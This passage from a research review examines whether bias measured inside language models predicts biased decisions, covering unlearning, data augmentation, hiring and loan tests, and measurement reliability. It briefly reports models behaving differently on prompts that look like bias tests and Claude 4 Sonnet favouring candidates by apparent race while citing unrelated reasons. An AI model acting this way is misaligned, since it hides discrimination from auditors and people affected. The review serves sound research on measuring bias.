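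Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They pretrained one model to classify gender and others to recognise features such as hats, then fine-tuned every layer to detect 11 other attributes. After fine-tuning on 1,024 pictures, the gender-trained model had a larger gap in false positives than the others for only four of the 11. The difference disappeared with more data, at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Modest changes to the mix of women and men in the fine-tuning pictures could also offset the inherited bias, with little loss of performance.

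Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement mostly to frozen layers, and the experiment with random squares supports their explanation. Together the two studies suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite a bias if it can change the whole network and the new data contain enough examples that contradict the bias. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning could also undo a repair if the new data contain the old stereotype.

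Jin and colleagues tried freezing a repaired model to protect the repair, with mixed results. On Gab, freezing lowered the false-alarm score from 12.2 to 7.8 but also reduced the model's performance. On Stormfront, the score rose from 6.9 to 8.2. They suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task and relies instead on simple but misleading cues.

### An unlearning method with four terms

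In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of experiment to instruction-tuned models and financial decisions. The question about unpaid loans comes from this study, whose 2026 revision is titled *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. The researchers reduced bias in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion).

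The method is a form of unlearning, which developers first used to remove harmful or private content from models. The training data consist of questions about money, each with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped answer. For "Who are wealthy?", these are "men" and "women". Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms.

| Term | Formula, averaged over questions | Effect of minimising it |
|---|---|---|
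| Unlearning | log P(stereotype) | Makes the stereotyped answer less likely |
| Learning | −log P(anti-stereotype) | Makes the other answer more likely |
| Gap | ( P(stereotype) − P(anti-stereotype) )² | Brings the two probabilities together |
| Preservation | KL divergence from the original model | Keeps other answers close to the original ones |

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The researchers calculate it on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that people often answer wrongly.

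The unlearning and learning terms alone can push the model past an even split. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can always lower the total loss by making the stereotyped answer less likely. Without the gap term, Gemma gave the anti-stereotyped answer a probability of 1.000 and Phi-3 gave it 0.992, which replaces one bias with its opposite. The gap term is the squared difference between the two answers' probabilities, so it penalises a preference in either direction. It is about 0.31 when the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22, but only 0.0036 when they are 0.53 and 0.47.

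The formulas do not guarantee an even split between the two answers. For Llama, the weights were 0.5 for the unlearning term, 0.25 for the learning term, and 1 each for the gap and preservation terms. If the two answers were the only possible ones, the unlearning and learning terms would outweigh the gap term at every point, and training would eventually reverse the preference. The preservation term and the length of training must therefore also help to keep the model near an even split. The researchers searched for the settings that narrowed the gap most on a separate set of questions, which would favour runs that happened to end near an even split.

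On questions about poverty, the gap between the two answers fell from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi-3. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. Results for wealth were mixed. Gemma gave women 62 per cent of the probability before debiasing and men 57.5 per cent afterwards, so its preference became smaller but now matched the stereotype.

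The repair also reduced the gap on some questions unlike those in the training data. On CrowS-Pairs, the gap fell from 0.616 to 0.427 in Llama but only from 0.631 to 0.600 in Phi-3.

### From the loan question to the decisions

Arzaghi and colleagues tested the repaired models on three public datasets. ACS Employment has 22,835 census records from Utah, used to predict whether a person has a job. Adult has 48,842 records, used to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants to classify as good or bad risks. The text version of each record includes statements such as "sex is male", so a model's associations with the word "male" could directly affect its prediction.

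They adapted the models in two ways. In one, they froze the language model and fed its vector for each person to a simple classifier. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA to answer yes or no. Because LoRA leaves the original weights in place, a reduction in bias made before fine-tuning is more likely to last than under the full fine-tuning that Steed and colleagues used.

The table covers the fine-tuned version of Llama. Arzaghi and colleagues calculate the equalized odds difference by adding the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, so it ranges from 0 to 2 here.

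| Measure for Llama | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on poverty questions | 0.560 | 0.059 |
| Adult: demographic parity difference | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Adult: equalized odds difference | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| German Credit: demographic parity difference | 0.050 | 0.118 |
| German Credit: equalized odds difference | 0.130 | 0.240 |

Unlearning removed 89 per cent of the gap on the poverty questions. On Adult, it removed less than 2 per cent of the demographic parity difference and about 7 per cent of the equalized odds difference. The model had predicted a high income for about 31 more men than women out of every 100 of each, and after unlearning the difference was still about 30. The classifier probably relies mainly on other information in the records, such as occupation and hours worked, or on the income gap in the training labels.

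On German Credit, the model that no longer linked women with poverty produced a larger gap in its decisions. The dataset is so small that chance could explain this. If a test set contained 60 women, a change of 0.068 in their approval rate would be about four people. The results are averages over three splits of the data, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

The fine-tuned classifiers also performed badly on this dataset. About 70 per cent of the applicants are good risks, so a bank that approved everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time and would have no gap between women and men. The fine-tuned models were right only 64 to 68 per cent of the time, with or without any repair. Their results are therefore weak evidence about unlearning, whether it seemed to do harm, as with Llama, or to help, as with Phi-3. With a frozen model, accuracy was about 80 per cent, and unlearning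 slightly reduced both of Llama's gaps but increased both of Gemma's.

### How consistent the improvements were

The fine-tuned classifiers give 27 comparisons between an original and a repaired model, one for each combination of three models, three datasets and three fairness measures. The third measure is accuracy parity, the difference in accuracy between women and men. Unlearning improved 23 results and worsened four. Of those four, three were for Llama and three were on German Credit.

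The researchers used a sign test, which considers only how many comparisons improved. If improvement and worsening were equally likely, the chance that at least eight of nine comparisons would improve is

(9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.0195

Demographic parity and equalized odds each improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset (reported p = 0.019 for both). Accuracy parity improved in seven (reported p = 0.089), which the paper acknowledges is not significant. These p-values are one-sided, so they test only for improvement. A two-sided test would double them to about 0.04 and 0.18.

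The test also treats the nine results as independent, although some of the same chance variation is likely to affect all three models trained on the same records. It does not account for the size of each change, so Llama's fall from 0.308 to 0.303 on Adult counts as much as Phi-3's fall from 0.138 to 0.070 on German Credit.

The researchers also kept the checkpoint of each classifier that had the highest accuracy on the test set, then reported its accuracy and fairness on those same records. This makes accuracy look better than it would on new applicants. They did this for both the original and repaired models, so it should distort the comparison between them less than the absolute figures.

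The direction of the results still favours a small benefit. With frozen models, unlearning improved 24 of 27 results, and all three exceptions came from Gemma on German Credit. The study lacks a comparison with a model trained for just as long on unrelated text, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the content of the unlearning questions.

Arzaghi and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish a direct or monotonic relationship between intrinsic bias and fairness in decisions. If the relationship were monotonic, each further reduction in intrinsic bias would make decisions somewhat fairer. Testing this would require several versions of the same model with progressively stronger unlearning. Steed and colleagues varied the strength of their bias mitigation in this way and found that fairness in decisions barely changed, but they used an older model and a different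 method.

### Repairing the model, the data or both

Arzaghi and colleagues also applied CDA to the task data by adding a copy of every record with the sex reversed. The table averages the published results for the three models on ACS Employment and Adult. It leaves out German Credit because of the problems with accuracy.

| Adaptation | Measure | No repair | Unlearning | CDA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
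| Frozen model | Demographic parity difference | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.154 |
| Frozen model | Equalized odds difference | 0.286 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.235 |
| Fine-tuned model | Demographic parity difference | 0.189 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Fine-tuned model | Equalized odds difference | 0.311 | 0.287 | 0.291 | 0.273 |

Excluding German Credit, unlearning did about as well as CDA or slightly better. Including that dataset would put CDA ahead in three of the four rows, but with frozen models CDA cut accuracy on it from about 80 to 72 per cent. CDA's smaller gaps on German Credit may partly come from classifiers that approve nearly everyone.

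Combining unlearning with CDA gave the lowest average in every row, and its advantage was largest with frozen models. Most of that advantage came from ACS Employment, where Llama's demographic parity difference was 0.084 with no repair, 0.071 after unlearning, 0.080 with CDA and 0.014 with both. The abstract's figure of up to 82 per cent improvement in demographic parity compares CDA alone with the combination. Unlearning alone reduced the difference by about 15 per cent. The difference also dropped sharply in the other two models when the methods were combined, and the researchers don't explain why the joint effect is so much larger than the sum of the separate ones.

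The paper reports that combining unlearning with CDA brought statistically significant gains on all three fairness measures, while CDA alone did so only on equalized odds. This difference seems to come from the number of results tested. The p-values for each method alone are consistent with tests on the nine results from fine-tuned models, but those for the combination are consistent with tests on all 18 results from frozen and fine-tuned models. A sign test on all 18 gives p-values below 0.01 on every measure for unlearning alone and for CDA alone. The sizes of the changes are therefore better evidence for combining the methods than the significance tests are.

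Repairs close to the final task had a clearer advantage in the earlier studies. Jin and colleagues got much lower false-alarm scores by repairing the model during the second task, and Tokpo and colleagues found that changing the task data helped more than any repair to BERT. Differences in method may explain why unlearning compares better. Unlearning retrained all the model's weights on questions about money, a subject close to the tasks, while Sent-debias only subtracts a direction from the finished vectors. Arzaghi and colleagues also used lighter fine-tuning, which leaves more of the repair in place. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

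Where CDA and unlearning have similar benefits, the choice may depend on how much training each requires. CDA doubles the training data for every new task, and on ACS Employment it raised the time for one round of fine-tuning from about 50 to 100 minutes. A developer can make a model unlearn a stereotype once and then reuse that model for many tasks, but only with access to its weights. A bank that rents a model through a text interface would have to ask the model's developer to apply unlearning.

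## From test scores to behaviour in real use

A company choosing between models can rely on a bias benchmark only if the scores predict how the models will behave in its product. Many people ask a chatbot for stories or advice, but few ask it to complete a phrase like "accountant is". Lum and colleagues, who questioned the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic tests, also checked in the 2025 version of their paper whether a standard benchmark predicts bias in longer, more realistic texts.

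### A benchmark against three writing tasks

Their benchmark came from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. They used the 40 WinoBias occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For each occupation, they ran the next-word test described earlier with 11 male and 11 female words, then scaled the probabilities so that the male and female totals add up to 1.

The models then wrote three kinds of text about the same occupations:

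- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a "persona", a sketch of an imaginary user that designers consult when planning a product
- a short paragraph for people learning English

Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts for every occupation and task. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. The researchers dropped texts without such pronouns, so the scores do not reflect how often a model avoided gender. They summarised the results with three metrics, each an average over occupations:

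neutrality = mean of | P(male) − P(female) |

skew = mean of ( P(male) − P(female) )

stereotype = mean of ( P(stereotypical gender) − P(other gender) )

A higher neutrality score means more bias, despite the name. A model that made every character male would score 1 on neutrality and skew but 0 on stereotype, because it would contradict the stereotype in half the occupations.

The study covered nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. The researchers could not get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so only seven models have a benchmark score. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the benchmark and each task across those seven models.

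| Metric | Bedtime stories | Personas | English exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Skew | 0.57 | 0.54 | −0.39 |
| Stereotype | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12, and none of the correlations is statistically significant. With only seven models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The models also come from only two families.

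The benchmark failed to identify the model that was least biased on the realistic task in all nine comparisons. A random choice among seven models would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time. Another weakness is that the comparison treats the most negative skew as the least biased, so a model that wrote only about women would rank as the least biased.

Results on the three realistic tasks did not predict one another either. The correlations between them, averaged over the metrics, were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18, so testing a model's personas for bias would have revealed little about bias in its bedtime stories. If this holds for more models, replacing the benchmark with a single realistic test would not solve the problem.

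Lum and colleagues also looked for agreement across occupations within each Llama 2 model and found little. Sivakumar and colleagues found very strong agreement of this kind, but they asked nearly the same question in both of their tests. The benchmark that Lum and colleagues used may partly explain the low agreement. Gendered words rarely follow "accountant is", so the score may depend on a tiny part of the model's probability. When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts, the benchmark scores varied more than the scores within any one writing task.

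They conclude that even extrinsic benchmarks fail to predict behaviour in realistic use, but the one they tested scores next-word probabilities, which many researchers would call intrinsic. They left out BBQ and StereoSet because turning those formats into long texts would have required more changes, so their results do not show whether BBQ scores predict bias in stories. The writing tasks also only approximate real use, and the researchers warn teachers not to choose a model based on the English exercises.

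### Tests of newer models

The models in that comparison are now several generations old, and later studies have tested newer ones on similar tasks. For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied the listening child's gender rather than the occupation in the story. Stories for sons contained 8.5 per cent more words about agency, such as ambition and achievement, and 6.7 per cent fewer about communion, such as warmth and friendship. The researchers did not compare these results with benchmark scores.

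Word counts only roughly measure how much communion and agency a story conveys. When three people rated 50 pairs of stories, their ratings correlated with the word counts at 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency. Muthukumarana and colleagues also found that the internal vectors of a small Llama model clearly encoded the listener's gender, but swapping them between "daughter" and "son" prompts changed the stories' vocabulary no more than random changes did. The researchers swapped only one token's vector at a time, at three layers, so other parts of the model could have carried the same information.

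*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) tested 12 models on writing personas and found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. GPT-5 nano was about as balanced between men and women as GPT-4, while GPT-5 mini was much less balanced and gave 41 per cent of its nonbinary personas jobs in IT. *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) studied how nine models completed job-related sentences in English and Italian. Gender bias remained in both languages, and the models had more trouble with gender-neutral wording in Italian.

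Test scores may differ from behaviour in real use partly because models respond differently to prompts that look like tests. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used "he" less and "they" more when prompts more closely resembled a familiar bias evaluation. A low bias score could therefore partly reflect how much the benchmark's prompts look like a test. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tested 13 models and found that a score from one fixed context often does not hold in others. It recommends that developers measure how much bias changes with whichever aspect of the context will vary in use.

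### Screening job applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a similar problem in hiring. They gave language models real CVs from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each CV to signal the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender (woman or man). They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with otherwise identical CVs.

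Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination. These seemed to work in a simple setting, where the four open-weight models showed racial gaps of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name (Meta, in one version), the job's location and text about its culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

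The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. WEAT had found that European American names were closer to pleasant words in older embeddings. If these models share that association, a test for it would have wrongly suggested that they would favour white candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text left the gaps much the same.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the gap. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to give a short explanation before deciding, but returned when the prompt limited interviews to the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent group, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. For example, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly for lacking experience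 at modern technology companies.

The simple setting may have looked fair partly because the models accepted nearly everyone. Gemma 2 recommended 95 per cent of candidates in that setting, which limits the gap between two groups of equal size to about 10 points. Mistral's rate fell from 87 per cent to 40 per cent in the realistic setting, which left room for a much larger gap. An audit that uses an easier cut-off than the employer does could therefore miss a large gap.

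### Editing the model during the decision

Karvonen and Marks next changed the open-weight models' internal vectors while the models were making decisions. They used synthetic examples to find a direction for race and another for gender at each layer. For each direction u, they replaced every vector v with

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Every candidate then has the same, neutral position in that direction. Setting the position to zero, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did, damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

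The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when a CV indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni network, although the synthetic examples contained no such clue. The table shows the edit's side effects (MMLU is a broad test of knowledge).

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Interview rate before and after the edit, realistic setting |
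|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The paper attributes the changed interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, the largest reported in the paper's summary, raising every group to the level of the most favoured one would have added only about 12 points to the average. The edit probably also made the model more lenient in general.

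The reduction in bias is still much larger and more consistent than what Arzaghi and colleagues achieved on income and credit data by unlearning stereotypes. Differences in method could explain this. Unlearning weakened one association, between gender and money, and the researchers then trained a classifier that could use other information about gender. Karvonen and Marks removed much of the information about race and gender, and no later training could restore it.

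Editing a model's internal state can therefore change its decisions, but the researchers could not reliably predict bias from that state. In an exploratory analysis, they tested whether features related to race or gender in the simple setting predicted which models would become biased in the realistic one. The correlation was suggestive, but they had too few models and too many ways of doing the analysis to draw a conclusion.

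The test was also less realistic than actual recruitment because most prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The CVs came with no data on how well the applicants would have done the job, so the researchers could measure whether the models treated identical applicants unequally, but not whether the models chose good employees.

### When the representation does the ranking

In some products, the vectors have a more direct effect. A job-matching service may turn each CV and job advertisement into a vector and rank candidates by how similar their vectors are to the advertisement's. No later classifier learns which information to use, so a bias in the vectors can affect the ranking directly.

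The size of a gap in similarity scores is hard to interpret without the ranking it produces. Suppose ten men score 0.800, 0.799 and so on down to 0.791 for similarity to a job advertisement, and ten equally qualified women each score 0.0045 less than the matching man. A shortlist of the top ten would then contain seven men and three women. If the scores were spread more widely, the same gap might not affect how many women made the shortlist.

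In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) audited six embedding models of the kind used for such matching. The main measure was the average similarity between men's and women's biographies in the same profession, where lower similarity counted as more bias. The average was 0.78 for a standard model and 0.60 for a version fine-tuned by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Fine-tuning the same standard model to separate relevant from irrelevant documents gave 0.76, which was not significantly different from 0.78.

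However, the effect of distillation was unstable. The difference between the models changed, and sometimes reversed, when Yadav shifted the vectors so that their average was zero or removed the main directions of variation. Distillation may have spread out the vectors for all the biographies, women's and men's alike. StereoSet results partly supported the finding of greater bias, but only in certain categories. The audit also did not rank candidates against job advertisements. Even when a product relies on representations, an intrinsic score needs checking against the product's results.

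### When one model feeds another

Other products pass text or pictures from one model to another. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a simple example in which one model described the emotion or activity of a person in a photograph and a second generated a new picture from the description.

For happy faces in one collection, the share of people who appeared female rose from 59 per cent in the originals to 92 per cent in the new pictures, while the share who appeared Asian fell from 16 per cent to under 1 per cent. In another collection, the published counts for happy people imply that the female share rose from 50 to 77 per cent. The paper's text repeats the figures of 59 and 92 per cent for this collection, but they do not match its counts. The model that wrote the descriptions also classified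 the people in the new pictures, so its errors could have affected the size of these changes.

Most descriptions used neutral words such as "person" and "they". A test of the first model's text could have found almost no gender bias, but the neutral wording left the second model to supply a gender. Neutral wording may therefore be a poor safeguard when another model completes the text, even if it is a good result for human readers. This matters for attempts to reduce bias by teaching models to avoid gendered language, such as the fine-tuning by Bouchouchi and colleagues, which worked for reading texts but not for bedtime stories.

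The change in who appeared in the pictures did not predict the change in errors. Dogan and colleagues measured how often the describing model correctly recognised the activity or emotion. For sports, the model did worse on pictures of women than of men, and the gap grew from 4 to 8 percentage points. For happiness in the same collection, it did better on pictures of women, and the gap shrank from 11 to 5 points even though women had become far more common.

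### Who can measure what

Tracing bias from a model's training corpus to a decision requires information that different organisations hold. For example, a bank might use a loan-scoring product that a software firm built on a model it pays to access through an API.

| Organisation | Can usually measure | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Corpus, internal vectors, probabilities, earlier checkpoints | The bank's applicants and their outcomes |
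| Software firm | Outputs for its own test cases, sometimes probabilities | The corpus and the model's weights |
| Bank | Approvals, staff decisions, repayment of approved loans | The corpus, the weights, and outcomes for refused applicants |

Researchers face the same limits. Lum and colleagues could not score every model on the benchmark because they lacked probabilities for some of them, and Karvonen and Marks could not edit the commercial models without access to their weights.

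Even with access only to outputs, the software firm can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, as Karvonen and Marks did with CVs, and count how often the decision changes. This would reveal unequal treatment in the finished product, but not whether it came from the corpus, the post-training or the firm's own prompt. The bank can compare error rates among approved customers if it knows each customer's group.

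No single organisation could therefore complete a framework that needs a score from every stage, and commercial secrecy and privacy law may prevent the organisations from pooling their data. They could share test items instead. The bank could write pairs of fictional applications, the developer could measure the model's vectors for them, and the software firm could record the product's decisions. This would link representations to decisions without revealing the corpus or any customer's records. However, only the bank could check whether the product makes more mistakes about one group than another, because that requires real customers' repayment records.

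The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty. It classifies most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of such systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for recruitment and credit systems to 2 December 2027. The provider is normally the firm that puts the system on the market. If that firm rents its model from a developer, it can examine its own loan records and test cases, but it would need the developer's help to examine the pretraining text.

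## When scores from different stages can be compared

Even if the developer, the software firm and the bank all shared their scores, they would still have to decide which scores to compare and how to interpret a correlation between two stages. Some of the field's apparent contradictions come from how researchers set up these comparisons, and small invented examples can reproduce them.

### Models, occupations and repeated runs

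The unit of analysis is what each data point in a comparison represents. Cao and colleagues used models as data points and found weak correlations, while Sivakumar and colleagues used occupations within a single model and found strong ones.

The table gives invented scores for three models and three occupations. Each cell shows the intrinsic score, then the extrinsic score, in percentage points towards men.

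| Model | Manager | Driver | Carpenter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 10 | 20 → 20 | 30 → 30 | 20 → 20 |
| B | 20 → 5 | 30 → 10 | 40 → 15 | 30 → 10 |
| C | 30 → 15 | 40 → 20 | 50 → 25 | 40 → 20 |

Within each model, the occupations keep their order and the correlation is exactly 1. Across the three model averages it is exactly 0, and pooling all nine cells gives 0.52. The early null results and the later high correlations can therefore both be right. A bank choosing between models needs the correlation across model averages.

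Across the four models that Sivakumar and colleagues tested, the correlation between the intrinsic and few-shot averages is 0.85. It drops to −0.26 without Llama 3 70B, which had the lowest bias on both tests. Four models are too few to tell whether intrinsic scores can be used to identify the fairest model.

Their five random seeds do not turn 40 occupations into 200 independent data points, because each seed tests the same occupations again. With 200 independent points, a correlation of 0.14 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, but with 40 it has to reach 0.31. Even the 40 occupations are not fully independent, because each WinoBias sentence offers two of them and a model that picks one rejects the other. These problems matter mainly for correlations much weaker than theirs.

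### Order, size and direction

In model B, the correlation is 1 even though the average bias fell by two-thirds. Pearson's coefficient does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by a constant. Model B's extrinsic scores are half its intrinsic scores minus 5, so both changes apply. Llama 3 70B is a real case of a high correlation alongside a large fall in bias. A study of bias transfer should therefore report the change in the average, and preferably the slope of the line, alongside the correlation.

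Even saying that a model's bias has "halved" assumes that the score is proportional to the bias. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) question this assumption in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* with an example from schools. If a teacher asks children to calculate 8!, 9! and 10!, a child who gets two right is not twice as good at arithmetic as one who gets one right, and most of the class will get none right. A bias test could likewise separate very biased models from extremely biased ones but fail to distinguish moderate from high bias.

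CrowS-Pairs counts a model's preferences without measuring their strength. Its score would not change if training doubled the strength of every preference but reversed none. Small shifts that reversed many weak preferences could change the score sharply.

A score without a sign creates a different problem, because it doesn't show the direction of the association. The table gives the association scores that Thaler and colleagues published for two groups of occupations in the outputs of OLMo 7B. A score of 0 means an even split, and 0.5 is the maximum.

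| Occupations | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective service | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Going by the unsigned scores, bias seems to vanish in protective service after post-training and grow sharply in healthcare support. If each score comes from a single overall share, though, both groups changed in much the same way. Women's share rose from about 12 to 50 per cent in protective service and from about half to 87 per cent in healthcare support, so post-training moved both groups towards women by between 35 and 39 points. Because the unsigned score leaves out the direction of bias, a comparison across stages needs a signed average as well.

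Even without bias, unsigned scores are also above zero on average, and they are higher when there is less data. Suppose a model writes about a man or a woman with equal probability. Chance alone gives an average distance from an even split of about 0.05 with 60 responses per occupation, and 0.12 with ten. Chance adds almost nothing to a corpus score based on thousands of sentences, so a researcher who compared that score with one from a small sample of outputs could report that the model had amplified a bias when the difference was only sampling noise.

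### How noise weakens a correlation

Reliability is the consistency of a measure when nothing relevant has changed. Statisticians often define it as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error, so it runs from 0 to 1. Van der Wal and colleagues adapt several kinds of reliability from psychology. A researcher can check whether human annotators agree, whether the items in a test give consistent results, whether reworded versions give similar scores, and whether the score stays similar when the model is retrained with another seed. They also suggest following a score over the last training steps, when the model is barely changing. If the score still fluctuates, a small difference between two finished models is weak evidence that their bias differs.

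Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained each kind of static embedding with 32 seeds. Most words had a reliability above 0.6, but rare words were more often unreliable. The choice of formula mattered more than the seed. The study compared three formulas: WEAT's single-word score, the relational inner product association and a count of a word's male-leaning and female-leaning neighbours. Across words, their scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. However, the way a single word's score varied from one gendered pair, such as "father" and "mother", to another generally differed between formulas.

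Measures for contextual models can be less stable. In *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues invented several distributions of gender, religion and ethnicity across occupations and trained BERT five times on each. Relative to their size, SEAT's gender scores varied almost four times as much between the five copies as scores based on a gender direction. The SEAT scores often changed sign, so the same training data could appear to favour men in one copy and women in another.

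Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √( reliability of first × reliability of second )

Suppose that the true correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias is 0.8, and that the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The expected observed correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.44. With 19 models, the number that Cao and colleagues tested, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a study of that size would miss the correlation slightly more than half the time. With the 12 models they used for generated text, a study would miss it about seven times in ten. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 39 models.

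A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that no link exists. But noise alone does not explain the early results. In this example, a study of 19 models would find a negative correlation only about 3 per cent of the time, and a study of 12 models about 8 per cent. Yet more than half of Cao and colleagues' correlations for toxicity and sentiment were negative. Either the true correlations were much weaker than 0.8, or the measures were far less reliable than assumed here, or they measured different things.

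Reliability also helps to explain why correlations within models tend to be higher, since the same test can rank occupations more reliably than it ranks models. Suppose model averages differ with a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurement error is also 3 points. The reliability is then 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5. If occupations within one model differ with a standard deviation of 30 points and the error for each occupation is 10 points, the reliability is 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9.

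A researcher can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but errors in the reliability estimates carry over into the result. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.6 would imply a true one of 1.10, which is impossible. Lengthening the tests is safer. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the number of comparable items raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67 and one of 0.6 to 0.75. The expected correlation in the example then rises from 0.44 to 0.57 without adding any models to the study.

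### Shared and separate test items

The attenuation formula assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which isn't true when both tests use the same sentences. An odd sentence may push both scores in the same direction. Psychologists call this a method effect, agreement that comes from similar methods rather than from the thing measured.

Suppose each score is the sum of a real bias and an effect of the wording, and the two have equal variance. If two stages have unrelated biases but share their wording, their scores will correlate at 0.5, so shared items can create agreement without any transfer of bias. The scores will also correlate at 0.5 if the biases are identical but the wording is unrelated, so using separate items can make a perfect link look half as strong.

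Schröder and colleagues knew what bias they had put into the training data, so they could check whether measures that agreed with each other were also correct. They gave every measure the same test sentences and compared scores across occupations. For religion, two measures based on projecting vectors correlated with each other at 0.96, but each correlated with the planted bias at −0.10. A researcher who didn't know the planted bias might have taken the 0.96 as confirmation. For gender, SEAT's single-word scores correlated with the planted bias at 0.64, and the two projection measures correlated with it at 0.35 and 0.37. Schröder and colleagues conclude that shared test cases make measures more compatible. This is true for gender, but the results for religion show that compatible measures can both be wrong.

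Van der Wal and colleagues recommend measuring each of several biases with each of several methods. A researcher might measure gender and age bias, using both a likelihood test and generated stories for each. If the two gender scores correlate at 0.5 across models, but the likelihood scores for gender and age correlate at 0.6, then the test format is influencing the results at least as much as the kind of bias, and the 0.5 is poor evidence of transfer.

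Wording can also be confounded with the stereotype being tested. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a StereoSet sentence about a woman facing "the boys club in the industry". The stereotyped words appear only in that sentence, so nobody can tell whether a model is responding to them or to the rest of the sentence. The paper's own benchmark, OccuGender, combines each of 40 occupations with each of 50 templates. Averaging over the templates isolates the effect of the occupation, at least for the kinds of wording included.

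The same design could distinguish transfer between stages from agreement caused by shared wording. A researcher could keep the occupations fixed, use 25 templates for the internal measure and the other 25 for the outputs, and then repeat the comparison with the same 25 for both. If the correlation were 0.9 with shared templates and 0.6 with separate ones, much of the agreement would depend on the wording. The 0.6 would be the better estimate of the correlation when users write their own prompts.

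### What each score is meant to measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct and its measurement. A construct, such as socioeconomic status, can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income. Every such inference rests on assumptions. Inferring socioeconomic status from income, for example, would understate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful measures of the construct.

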